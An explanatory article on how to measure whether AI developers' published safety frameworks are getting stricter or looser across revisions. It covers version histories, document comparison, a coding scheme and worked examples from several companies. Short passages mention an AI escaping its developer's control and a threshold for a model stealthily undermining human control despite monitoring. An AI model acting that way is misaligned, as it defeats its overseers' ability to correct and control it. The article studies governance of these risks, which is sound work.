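# Are AI developers' safety frameworks getting stricter or looser? Measuring the direction of their revisions

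## Safety frameworks and what it means for one to tighten or loosen

A safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks address catastrophic dangers: help with making biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organisation that proposed the idea in 2023.

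All twelve documents include some plan for updating them, since developers expected to learn more about the risks and how to test for them. A revision is therefore not a sign of trouble in itself. Its direction matters, but is hard to establish because a framework contains many separate promises, and one revision can change dozens of them at once.

### What a framework contains

The documents vary a good deal in length and ambition, but most of them share the same working parts.

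A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model seriously dangerous without extra protection. For instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry in OpenAI's framework when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Most thresholds are qualitative, like this one. Microsoft argues in its framework that this leaves flexibility while the science is young. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has used numbers. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these frameworks change, xAI's December 2025 framework made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of model honesty.

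Evaluations test whether a model has crossed a threshold. A framework can specify when they happen and how hard the testers must try, which matters because a model tested with little effort looks safer than it is. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment when a model's "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had increased fourfold or when six months' worth of smaller improvements had accumulated.

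A framework also specifies the safeguards that a developer must have ready once a model crosses the threshold. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from theft. Others limit what users can do with the model, through filters, monitoring and restricted access.

A framework also needs to specify what the developer will do if the result is bad and the safeguards are not ready. The developer might hold back the release or stop developing the model. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

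Governance covers who makes these decisions, who checks them and what the public gets to see, and it is often thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

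Together, the parts form an if-then rule: if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place before doing Z. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model still in development reaches the "Critical" threshold, which is above "High", OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The word "sufficiently" leaves OpenAI to judge when it has done enough. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which triggered the requirement for stronger safeguards. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

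### The main frameworks and their versions

Seven of the twelve developers have published more than one labelled version. The dates below come from Zhu's collection of framework texts, whose latest entries are from July 2026.

| Developer | Framework | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (Sept 2023), 2.0 (Oct 2024), 2.1 (Mar 2025), 2.2 (May 2025), 3.0 (Feb 2026), 3.1 and 3.2 (Apr 2026), 3.3 (May 2026), 3.4 (July 2026) |
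| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta (Dec 2023), 2 (Apr 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (May 2024), 2.0 (Feb 2025), 3.0 (Sept 2025), 3.1 (Apr 2026) |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | First version (June 2024), 2.0 (July 2026) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework; since 2026, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 1.1 (Feb 2025), 2 (Apr 2026) |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 1 (Feb 2025), second version (Feb 2026) |
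| xAI | Risk Management Framework; new name since Dec 2025 | Two drafts (Feb 2025), then Aug 2025, Dec 2025, June 2026 |

Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA have one labelled version each in the same collection.

Version numbers are only a rough guide to how a framework changed. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) calls version 3.0 "a comprehensive rewrite" and version 2.2 "a minor revision", but version 2.2 still loosened the policy's security standard. It amended a footnote so that the standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the only explicit exclusion was for highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control.

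More changes were under way in the second half of 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 18 November, it described its safeguards from training to release in the post *Managing frontier AI risk*. In its roadmap of 19 October, Anthropic announced another policy framework, on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

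### Level and change

A framework's level is how strict it is on a given date, and its change is whether it became stricter or looser from one version to the next. Most published assessments measure level, but readers can easily mistake them for measures of change.

Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's framework highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2 when the study appeared in late 2025. In February 2026 the company released version 3.0, which dropped its pledge to stop training a model that reached a set threshold unless it could be certain of safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In Zhu's coding of that revision, weakened and removed commitments far outnumber strengthened ones. The highest-scoring framework therefore loosened within months, and its score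 gave no indication that it would. Cohere's framework has only one version, so there are no revisions whose direction can be measured.

A framework can loosen and still be stricter than one that is tightening. Suppose one framework's strictness score drops from 34 to 30 while another's rises from 8 to 12, which leaves the first still 18 points stricter. That gap would matter to someone choosing which company to trust today, but someone asking whether voluntary promises last would care about the first framework's four-point drop.

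Scoring each version of a framework and subtracting the scores can miss changes. Zhu considered using an outside scoring scheme but rejected it because a commitment that no criterion covers could be removed without affecting the score. A gain on one criterion can also offset a loss on another.

A tighter framework is not always a better one. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that the extra days had improved the testing. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months so that its teams would not have to rush. The longer interval is a weaker commitment on paper but may have been a sensible change, and a measure of direction cannot show whether it was.

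### Ratchet and erosion

People who follow these documents tend to think either that commitments mostly get stronger over successive revisions and stay that way (the ratchet hypothesis) or that they mostly get weaker (the erosion hypothesis).

Competition between developers could plausibly act as a ratchet on safety frameworks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this competition the "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few such messages those companies take much more interest in the practice. If the same happened with frameworks, rivals would add one developer's promise to their own next versions, and a developer that withdrew a promise would lose talent and goodwill.

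The argument that safety frameworks erode also starts from competition, and Amodei grants that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive gave competition as a reason for the 2026 rewrite, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Stelling and colleagues describe a slower way for standards to erode. Several developers measure their models' risk relative to what competitors have already released, so standards could fall across the industry without any one company appearing to lead the decline.

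The hypotheses predict different patterns of revision. If there is a ratchet, strengthened commitments should consistently outnumber weakened ones between consecutive versions, and later versions should usually restore any commitment that was weakened. If there is erosion, weakened and removed commitments should be the majority in most pairs of versions, and the losses should last. The losses should also fall on the most burdensome commitments as the time for keeping them approaches. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0, which Zhu quotes, describes restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". That is consistent with erosion, but equally consistent with a company discovering that it had promised something unworkable, and readers cannot tell which it was from the policy's wording.

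A single revision can't show whether a framework is getting stricter or looser over time. Two months after version 3.0, Anthropic's version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports, which made the framework stricter in that respect. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver each have only one pair of versions in the table above, which is enough to show the direction of one revision but not a trend. So far, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have enough versions to begin to show one.

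### Hard commitments and process commitments

There is a more specific version of the erosion story, in which developers began with hard commitments and have replaced them with descriptions of process. Two invented sentences show the contrast:

> If a model completes half the tasks in our published cyberattack test, we will withhold it until an outside auditor publishes a finding that the model's safeguards work.

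> We will assess each model's cyberattack abilities before release, and our safety committee will review the results and decide which safeguards are appropriate.

The sentence about the auditor is a hard commitment. It states a trigger (half the tasks) and an action (withholding the model), and it leaves the company little discretion. Outsiders can also check compliance, because the test is public and anyone can see whether the auditor's finding came out before the model did. The sentence about the committee is a process commitment. Its wording is just as firm, since both sentences use "will", but a developer could follow it to the letter and still release anything, because it requires a review without restricting the outcome.

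Process commitments are useful because a promise such as publishing a risk report every six months is easy to check, and a report can embarrass a company into acting. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that the first version of Anthropic's policy already combined its pledge to pause with procedural promises, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer and updating the policy regularly. By 2026 the balance appeared to have shifted towards process. The main headings in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) are recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, and the part on risk reports has subsections on timing, procedures, publication and external review.

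The early commitments were less firm than people sometimes remember, though. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". This specifies a trigger and an action, but Anthropic decides what is acceptable. The same weakness was common across the field. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve developers less than 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and found thresholds that depend on words like "severe". Any claim that firm promises have turned into process has to start from how firm each commitment originally was.

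The swap is also easy to miscount. Suppose a developer deletes one promise to withhold dangerous models and adds three promises to report on them. Someone who tallies additions against deletions would find two more commitments than before and call the revision a tightening, even though it removed the only promise that fixed what would happen to a dangerous model.

Such wording now has legal weight. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and justify any material modification within thirty days, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Softening a verb can therefore change what a regulator can enforce, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation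 of the California law.

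## Which texts to compare

Even careful coding can't correct a comparison of the wrong texts. This mistake is easy to make because developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version number, or move promises into a different document.

### Building a set of versions

Zhu released the most complete collection in September 2026. Its 52 entries are 43 framework texts from the twelve developers and 9 companion documents, which are separate policies that developers publish alongside their frameworks. Zhu left out the reports that accompany individual models because they describe what a company did on one occasion.

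For each developer, Zhu listed the versions found first in the company's framework pages and version histories, then in announcements and the Internet Archive. Zhu could use outside trackers as leads, but did not accept a tracker's listing or a gap in the numbering as proof that a version existed. The rule about gaps avoids some fruitless searches. For example, Meta (2025) numbered its framework 1.1 even though it introduced that text as the "first iteration."

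Titles are no more reliable than version numbers for deciding which texts to compare. Meta renamed its framework in April 2026 but kept its structure of catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios, so the new document continues the old series. Microsoft's main framework and a companion document from OpenAI are both called Frontier Governance Framework.

Zhu stored each file as published, with a plain-text copy and a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. Readers who download a framework can use the hash to check whether they have the same file. Thirty-five files came from the developers and fourteen from the Internet Archive. The collection has every framework version Zhu knew of, but only six of the nine companion documents, because Zhu could not recover three known versions of one Anthropic companion document.

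Of the 43 framework texts, nine are replacement files and three are Korean-language texts from Naver. Excluding these leaves 31 labelled versions. Seven developers have more than one version, and their 26 versions form 19 pairs of consecutive versions.

For the main results, Zhu traced commitments through only 12 of those 19 pairs. Anthropic had published a marked-up text showing every edit for five of the others. Those pairs added little to a study mainly about whether companies disclose their changes, so Zhu traced only one of them, as a check. The remaining two pairs are Anthropic's version 2.0 to 2.1 and Google DeepMind's version 1.0 to 2.0.

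These gaps matter more to someone studying the direction of revisions. Anthropic's loosening of a security standard in version 2.2 is in one of the gaps, because the traced pairs go straight from version 2.0 to version 2.2. Google DeepMind's counts begin only with its second version.

In similar earlier work, *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2020) used the Internet Archive to collect 1,071,488 privacy policies from more than 130,000 websites. It took one snapshot of each site per half-year, as close as possible to the end of March or September. That would be too infrequent for safety frameworks. Anthropic published versions 3.0 to 3.3 between February and May 2026, and a half-yearly snapshot would have caught only one of the four.

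The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to AI companies' policies on its Watchtower site, including unannounced ones. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes both changes and apparent breaches that the project has found. The log is useful for finding revisions, but it does not measure how much of a framework changed or in which direction. Zhu's collection adds a fixed set of texts to count from and each company's own account of its revisions.

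### Different texts under one label

Nine of Zhu's files replaced an earlier file with the same version label. Most of the differences are trivial. Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft repaired some broken characters. Magic, a small developer of coding models, updated the test scores it had used to explain one of its thresholds but did not change the threshold itself. Zhu found material changes only in Meta's March 2025 replacement, which contained two.

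One change affected which models the framework covers. Meta's February version applied to forthcoming "most advanced models and systems that match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. The March version dropped "match or" and the first "most advanced", so its stated scope no longer included a new model that only equalled the best existing ones. That could exclude the best model of a developer trying to catch up with the leaders.

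The other change concerned Meta's promise not to release a high-risk model. In the February text, the promise covered models that gave significant help towards "a catastrophic outcome". In the March text, it covered models that gave such help towards "a threat scenario", which Meta describes as one essential part of the path to a catastrophe. Helping with one part should be easier than helping with the whole, so the new wording probably covers more models. If so, Meta loosened one commitment and tightened another in the same unannounced edit.

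The February text gave outsiders grounds to argue that a model matching the frontier was covered, and Meta's March edit removed those grounds. Meta may only have been making the wording consistent, since the February glossary already limited "frontier AI" to models that exceed the most advanced ones, and the February table of thresholds already referred to threat scenarios.

The replacement also left two texts labelled version 1.1, which complicates any comparison with version 2. Zhu's comparison quotes the February trigger, so it starts from a text that Meta had replaced a year before the 2026 revision. Any March change that survived into version 2 would then look like part of that revision. It would be better to treat a material replacement as a separate version and start the next comparison from the last text in force.

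### Commitments that move to another document

A commitment that disappears from a framework may still exist in another document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the requirements of California's SB 53, while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. Two months later, version 3.0 of the policy no longer contained earlier plans for security audits, which included independent checks of Anthropic's threat modelling, audits of a sample of its security controls and tests by renowned outside experts. Zhu found a shorter statement in the compliance framework that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed", and changed the commitment's code from "removed" to "relocated".

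That code depends on a document from the wrong date. Zhu had only the July 2026 version of the compliance framework, but the audit plans were removed from the policy in February. Anthropic has withdrawn the framework's three earlier versions from the portal that hosts it, so readers can't check there whether the shorter statement already existed when the longer one disappeared. A changelog remains, but it can't replace the texts. Its March 2026 entry records that Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four risk categories, but not whether they became stricter or looser.

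Moving a commitment to another document can also change whether it is legally binding. Gallagher argues that Anthropic now has a detailed voluntary policy and a vague, legally binding one. A promise that moves from the voluntary policy to the binding one might become enforceable but lose most of its content. The weakening share counts every move as a loss, which is reasonable for the audit plans but would be too strict for a promise moved word for word into the binding policy.

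Companion documents can also change between framework versions. On 2 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had updated its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, after meeting two of them. Zhu's list includes the roadmap as of February and July but not the April update. Eight of the nine companion documents in Zhu's collection are Anthropic's and the other is OpenAI's. If Google DeepMind had moved a promise into a separate policy, someone using only Zhu's collection couldn't tell that the promise had been moved rather than removed.

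### Summaries, archive copies and page monitors

Some versions are not available in full. Naver's 2024 framework is publicly available only as an English summary page, according to Zhu, who compared this summary with the full version 2.0. Zhu warns that the comparison overcounts additions, because a promise that was in the 2024 framework but omitted from the summary would look new in version 2.0. The comparison could also miss losses, since it would not detect a promise that was in the 2024 framework but absent from both the summary and version 2.0.

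Archive copies can have smaller omissions. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has a plain-text copy of the February text of Meta's framework that lacks most of the footnotes. A copy like that would be useless for checking Anthropic's version 2.2, where the change was in a footnote.

Automated monitors have the opposite problem, because they report changes that don't matter. On 14 July 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms and policies, recorded a change to Meta's framework that only replaced one news link with another. By early October, it had listed 27 "important changes" to the framework in three months. It rated 20 of them low-severity, and nearly all of those involved the headlines shown beside the text. For the other seven, it gave only a count of modified sentences.

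Worse, ConductAtlas was capturing a Meta newsroom post from February 2025 instead of the framework itself, and Meta had since replaced the document that the post described. Similarly, ConductAtlas logged a change to OpenAI's companion document in July 2026 because the announcement page had lost its title line and gained the word "Loading". Monitoring an announcement page can also miss a real revision, because a company can replace the linked file without changing the page.

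### Choosing a baseline

A researcher must also choose what to compare each version with. Zhu used the previous version, which isolates the changes in one revision and allows a researcher to check the developer's own account of them. But the baseline resets with each revision, so a long series of small loosenings never looks large. The pairs also span very different lengths of time. xAI's two drafts of February 2025 are ten days apart, while Naver's two versions are two years apart.

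Comparing each version with the first shows how far a framework has moved overall, but the result depends heavily on where the developer began. Gallagher describes xAI's first draft as largely placeholders, so almost any finished framework would look like an improvement on it. This comparison also misses any promise that a developer added later and then dropped.

A third option is to compare each commitment with the strictest wording the developer has ever published for it. This tests the ratchet hypothesis most directly, because a working ratchet would never let a commitment fall below its previous high point. But the strictest wordings may come from different versions, and together they could describe a policy the company never had at any one time. The method is also biased toward finding loosening unless it records new high points as well as falls, because otherwise an existing commitment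 can only match its strictest wording or fall short of it.

An outside standard lets us compare developers with each other, but it has to stay fixed. Stelling and colleagues also took the best score any developer had achieved on each of their criteria, which gave a combined score of 54%. That score is useful for seeing what the industry has shown to be possible, but it is a poor baseline for measuring change. If the leading developer on some criterion weakened its framework, the baseline would fall and the other developers would appear to have moved closer to it.

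Anyone using an outside standard also needs to record which text they assessed. METR's list of the twelve policies gives version numbers for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not for Meta, whose version 1.1 exists in two forms.

### Why counts from successive pairs cannot be added

Suppose an invented developer publishes three versions of a framework with these commitments:

| Commitment | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
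|---|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities | Every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
| Hire an outside auditor each year | Yes | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents within 30 days | No | Yes | No |
| Keep test records | 1 year | 1 year | 5 years |

From version 1 to version 2, the developer weakens the testing commitment, removes the audit and adds incident reporting. From version 2 to version 3, it weakens testing again, removes incident reporting, brings back the audit and strengthens record-keeping. Across the two revisions, this makes two weakened commitments, two removed, two added and one strengthened. Comparing version 1 directly with version 3 shows only one weakened commitment, testing, and one strengthened, record-keeping.

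Adding up the changes between consecutive versions gives a weakening share of 80% (four losses among five changes to existing commitments), while comparing only the first and last versions gives 50%, a large enough difference to change the verdict. The 80% figure counts testing twice. It also counts the audit's removal as a loss but ignores its return, because the weakening share leaves out additions. Under this method, a loss would still count even if the developer had removed the promise by mistake and restored it a month later.

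Pairwise totals count changes accurately, but they don't measure how many commitments a framework has lost, because they can count the same commitment more than once. For example, Zhu coded Anthropic's promise to pause as weakened in version 2.0, and what remained of it as weakened again in version 3.0.

Comparing only the endpoints also misses what happened between them. The invented developer had no outside auditor while version 2 was in force, and restoring the audit later would do little to help if it had released a dangerous model during that time. A full record would follow each commitment through every version and give both the number of changes and the net result. Zhu's published coding does not provide this directly, because it labels commitments afresh for each pair of versions. Calculating endpoint figures for Anthropic would require matching the commitments across pairs and tracing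 the missing steps between versions 2.0 and 2.2.

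## Coding each commitment as strengthened, weakened or unchanged

A researcher has to turn two long versions of a framework into a list of changes that other people can check. Zhu did this with a codebook, a set of written rules for coders. A coder lists the commitments in the earlier version, looks for each one in the later version, decides whether any difference is material, and records its direction. After a first round of coding with a draft codebook, Zhu settled six questions that had come up and froze the rules on 3 September 2026.

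### What counts as a commitment

A sentence counts as a commitment if the developer is its grammatical subject and the verb expresses some degree of commitment, from "must" down to "may" or "consider". Present-tense statements of practice ("we encrypt our models' weights") and conditional promises also count. Zhu excludes background on risks, definitions of terms, other parties' duties and reports of past tests. Definitions of thresholds do count, because one of the codebook's categories covers which results amount to crossing a threshold.

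Each commitment goes into one of nine categories. The first six in this table concern how the developer gathers evidence about its models and what it does with the results. The sample promises are invented.

| Category | What it covers | Sample promise |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of evaluation | Which abilities and risks the developer tests for | "We will test for help with biological weapons." |
| Trigger and threshold | When tests happen and what result counts as crossing a line | "We will test again every six months." |
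| Method | How the tests work | "We will give the model tools during testing." |
| Third-party involvement | Outside testers, government access, audits | "An outside laboratory will repeat our tests." |
| Disclosure | What the developer shares, with whom and when | "We will publish the results before release." |
| Consequence | What a result obliges the developer to do | "If a model fails, we will not release it." |
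| Governance | Who decides and who oversees | "The board will approve every exception." |
| Security | Protection against theft | "We will encrypt model weights." |
| Mitigation | Other protective measures | "We will monitor accounts for misuse." |

The "mitigation" category covers only measures that don't depend on a test result, so a promise to add filters if a model fails a test would go under "consequence".

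### Comparing a commitment with its counterpart

A commitment's counterpart is the passage in the later version that covers the same category and object, even if its wording, number or place in the document has changed. If there is no counterpart, the coder records the commitment as removed, or as relocated if it now appears in a companion document or among the framework's recommendations. The coder then searches the later version for commitments with no predecessor and records those as added.

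Coders can disagree about whether a new commitment is the counterpart of an old one. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped version 2.2's rule about when a full assessment was due. Zhu first coded the rule as removed, then changed the code to weakened, reasoning that the new schedule of risk reports every three to six months serves the same purpose. Both codes count as losses, so the weakening share is the same either way.

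Missing a counterpart distorts the results more when the new promise is stronger. Suppose a developer replaces "we may consult outside experts" with "an independent laboratory will test every model". A coder who matches the two sentences records one strengthened commitment, while a coder who misses the match records one removal and one addition. Since the weakening share leaves out additions, a clear improvement is then counted only as a loss. Coders should therefore search thoroughly for a counterpart before they record a commitment as removed.

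Once the coder has a counterpart, a difference is material if it alters at least one of six dimensions:

- scope, meaning the models, risks or activities that the promise covers
- the threshold or trigger that sets it off
- the actor, including any outside party
- the strength of the obligation
- the scope of disclosure
- the consequence of a result

Zhu chose these six dimensions because each is a separate way in which the same promise can bind the developer differently. A commitment is strengthened if at least one dimension moves towards greater obligation and none moves the other way, and weakened if the reverse is true. If none of the six has moved, the commitment is coded "retained", meaning unchanged, however much the wording differs.

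### The ladder of obligation and the rule about lists

To judge the strength of an obligation, Zhu ranks verbs on a ladder with four rungs:

1. "must", "will", "commit to", and present-tense statements of practice
2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
3. "may", "could", "consider"
4. "recommend", "encourage"

A commitment that drops a rung is weaker, and a swap within a rung, such as "must" for "will", changes nothing.

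The most debatable choice here is to put present-tense statements on the top rung. Zhu argues that policy documents normally use the present tense for standing commitments. But "we encrypt our models' weights" could simply describe what a company does now, and the company could stop without obviously breaking a promise. A developer that replaced every "will" with the present tense would show no change under this codebook. A lower rung, though, would penalise companies for a common drafting style.

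Frameworks contain many lists, and revisions often shorten them. Deleting an item is a material change if the list follows "including", because that list defines the scope of the promise, but not if it follows "for example", "such as" or "e.g.", which only introduce illustrations. Suppose a developer promises to "test for dangerous abilities, including cyberattacks and deception" and later deletes "deception". That revision weakens the commitment, but it would have left the commitment unchanged if the promise had said "for example" instead of "including".

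The rule is consistent with a convention in *Reading Law*, Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner's guide to legal interpretation, that "include" introduces a list that may be incomplete. An incomplete list still commits the developer to every item it names, whereas examples can be removed without changing the promise they illustrate. Zhu also treats a list as defining scope, whatever word comes before it, if the list states what the developer is promising.

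### Four real changes

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) committed the company to an explicit discussion every six months about how to improve the framework. In Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the interval is "at least every twelve months". The two commitments are easy to match because both are about governance and describe the same discussion. The actor and the verb, "will", are also the same, but the interval is a trigger and it has doubled, so Zhu codes the commitment as weakened. The words "at least" make no difference, because Microsoft was always free to hold extra discussions. Microsoft's changelog attributes the change to "regulatory obligations", and the EU's Code of Practice does require a framework assessment only once every twelve months, but having a good reason for a change does not affect how it is coded.

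Google DeepMind has changed its commitment to update safety cases, which are arguments, open to assessment, that the developer has reduced a model's severe risks to an appropriate level. In version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the safety case "will be updated" after release through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards) and revised threat models. In version 3.0 (2025), published seven months later, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The change from "will" to "may" is a drop of two rungs on the ladder, and "if deemed necessary" adds further discretion. Zhu codes this as weakened, in the consequence category.

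The coder has to make two decisions about that example. Version 3.0 has a new sentence under which material updates to a safety case "will be submitted" for internal review. A coder could treat it as part of the same commitment or as an addition, but the promise to update is weakened either way. The coder must also decide whether to count "the safety case will be updated", because its subject is the safety case, not Google, and so it isn't a commitment under a literal reading of the codebook. Zhu sensibly includes it, since otherwise a developer could remove a promise from the count by writing it in the passive.

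Google DeepMind's list of monitoring sources is harder to code. In version 2.0, periodic reviews of safeguards should draw on "information like" misuse incidents, results from continued testing, monitoring statistics, and updated threat analysis. Version 3.0 refers only to "post-market monitoring". Zhu codes this as weakened, in the method category, because the new text is less specific.

That code seems to conflict with the rule about lists. "Like" means much the same as "such as", so the four sources would be only examples and deleting them wouldn't matter. A coder could reply that the list was the substance of the commitment, because without it readers can't tell what the monitoring involves. The review schedule is a stronger reason for the same code. Version 2.0 had safeguards reviewed "periodically", and version 3.0 has no matching schedule, so the trigger weakened even if the list didn't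 matter.

Another of the codebook's examples has a similar problem. It concerns the replacement of three named Google councils with an "appropriate governance function", but version 2.0 gave the three names only as examples, after the words "such as". A separate sentence nearby is again better evidence. It gave one of the councils, the AGI Safety Council, the job of reviewing how Google implemented the framework, and version 3.0 does not name that council.

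Zhu's example of an immaterial change is a capability level that gets a new number but keeps the same force and scope. Google DeepMind's "Instrumental Reasoning Level 2" is a similar case. It describes a model that can reason so stealthily that, even with monitoring, Google can't rule out the model undermining human control. In Google's version 3.0, the definition is in a renumbered table in a different section, but the wording is identical apart from a capital letter and a comma. None of the six dimensions has changed, so the definition is coded as unchanged.

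A coder who skipped the rest of the table would miss a change to the level below. For Level 1, Google's version 2.0 prescribed an automated monitor for high-stakes deployments. In version 3.0, such a monitor "may be applied" in high-stakes internal deployments, so the commitment is weaker and covers fewer deployments.

### Changes in both directions

Some revisions strengthen and weaken the same commitment. Suppose a developer's framework has this sentence:

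> We will report serious incidents to our board within 30 days.

The next version replaces it with this one:

> We will report serious incidents to our board and to the public within 90 days.

The public now hears about incidents, which strengthens disclosure, but the deadline is three times as long. Zhu codes any such change as weakened and flags it as mixed.

Counting mixed changes as weakened can determine whether a revision is judged looser overall. Suppose a revision materially changes ten commitments, of which three are purely weaker, three are purely stronger and four are mixed. The weakening share is 70% under this rule, but it would be 50% if mixed changes were excluded and 30% if they counted as strengthened.

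A strict rule prevents a developer from cancelling out a loss by adding a gain to the same sentence, but it also records a large gain as a loss if a small loss comes with it. Under its 2025 framework, Microsoft would make updates public upon adoption "where appropriate", which left Microsoft to decide when that was. In 2026, it replaced this with a promise to publish all material revisions within 30 days, with publication upon adoption optional. The deadline is looser, but publication of material revisions is now guaranteed. Most readers would probably call that an improvement, yet a coder following the rule would have to record the commitment as weakened.

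Zhu flagged 54 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments as mixed. Leaving these out lowers the overall weakening share from 75% to 70%, and counting them all as strengthened lowers it to about 58%. The rule for coding mixed changes therefore inflates the share, but most changes would be weakenings without it.

### Three simpler methods

Zhu considered and rejected three other ways to identify changes. Each would take less judgment than the codebook but would produce errors.

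Counting every edit to a framework's text can overstate how much its commitments changed, and it doesn't show the direction of the changes. Anthropic's marked-up comparison of versions 3.0 and 3.1 is a useful test, because Zhu also traced that revision commitment by commitment. The comparison shows 15 edited passages. Six are editorial, such as a new date and version number, and the other nine produce only five material changes, so a count of edits would be three times too high. It would also give a new date the same weight as a change from "will" to "may".

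A framework's requirements can change without any edit to its text. Since 2026, Microsoft has screened any model that falls under the frontier-model rules of applicable laws, such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. If a legislature narrowed one of these laws, Microsoft's framework could cover fewer models. Zhu's codebook would also miss this change, because it compares only the texts.

Scoring verbs alone is quicker and easy to automate, but it would catch only one of the four real examples, the change to safety cases. Microsoft doubled its interval but used "will" in both versions. According to Zhu, most of the material changes in the collection are to scope, actor or consequence. Some of the most serious weakenings leave the verb equally strong. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic replaced "we commit to pause" with "we will act promptly to reduce interim risk".

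Scoring commitments by their verbs can also miss improvements. In 2025, Microsoft said it used outside evaluators "as appropriate", without saying who decided. In 2026, it gave that decision to internal experts independent of the team developing the model. Both sentences are in the present tense, so the verb score would not change.

An outside rubric measures how strong a commitment is, not how it has changed. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 50% for monitoring whether its safeguards still work, and quoted the "may be updated" sentence as the most explicit reference to such monitoring. Zhu codes the same sentence as a weakening. Both judgments can be right, because the sentence is weaker than what it replaced but still better than what most rivals offer.

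Rubrics with broad grades can also miss small revisions. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F. One sign of a robust framework under this rubric is that the company continually reviews it and updates it where appropriate. A grader could easily give Microsoft the same mark whether it reviewed its framework every six months or every twelve. A company could even earn credit for frequent revisions that loosened its framework.

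### How finely to split commitments

All these counts depend on where one commitment ends and the next begins. For example, in version 3.0, Anthropic removed from its policy plans for security audits that covered three types of check. Zhu treats the plans as one commitment and so counts one loss. A coder who treated each type of check as a separate commitment would count three.

How a coder splits commitments affects the weakening share most when a revision makes few changes. xAI's December 2025 revision made four material changes to existing commitments, and one was a weakening, so its weakening share is 25%. If a coder split the weakened commitment into three, all of them weakened, the share would rise to 50% (three of six). Splitting one of the strengthened commitments into three instead would lower it to 17% (one of six).

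A document's layout can lead coders to count one commitment as two without noticing. In version 2.0 of Google's framework, one process for updating safety cases covered both misuse and AI research. Google gave these topics separate sections in version 3.0 and repeated the "may be updated" sentence in each. A coder who works forward from version 2.0 finds one weakened commitment but might count two when working backward from version 3.0.

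Zhu tested how splitting affects a different measure, the share of material changes that a developer's own account does not fully identify. That share is 64% when counted by commitment. Zhu then grouped the 392 changes into 170 document sections. The share fell to 49% when a section counted as disclosed if the account fully identified any change in it, and to 58% when a section counted as undisclosed if more than half its changes were undisclosed. The choice of unit can therefore shift a headline number by 15 percentage points, though these figures do not show how far it would shift the share of commitments coded as weakened.

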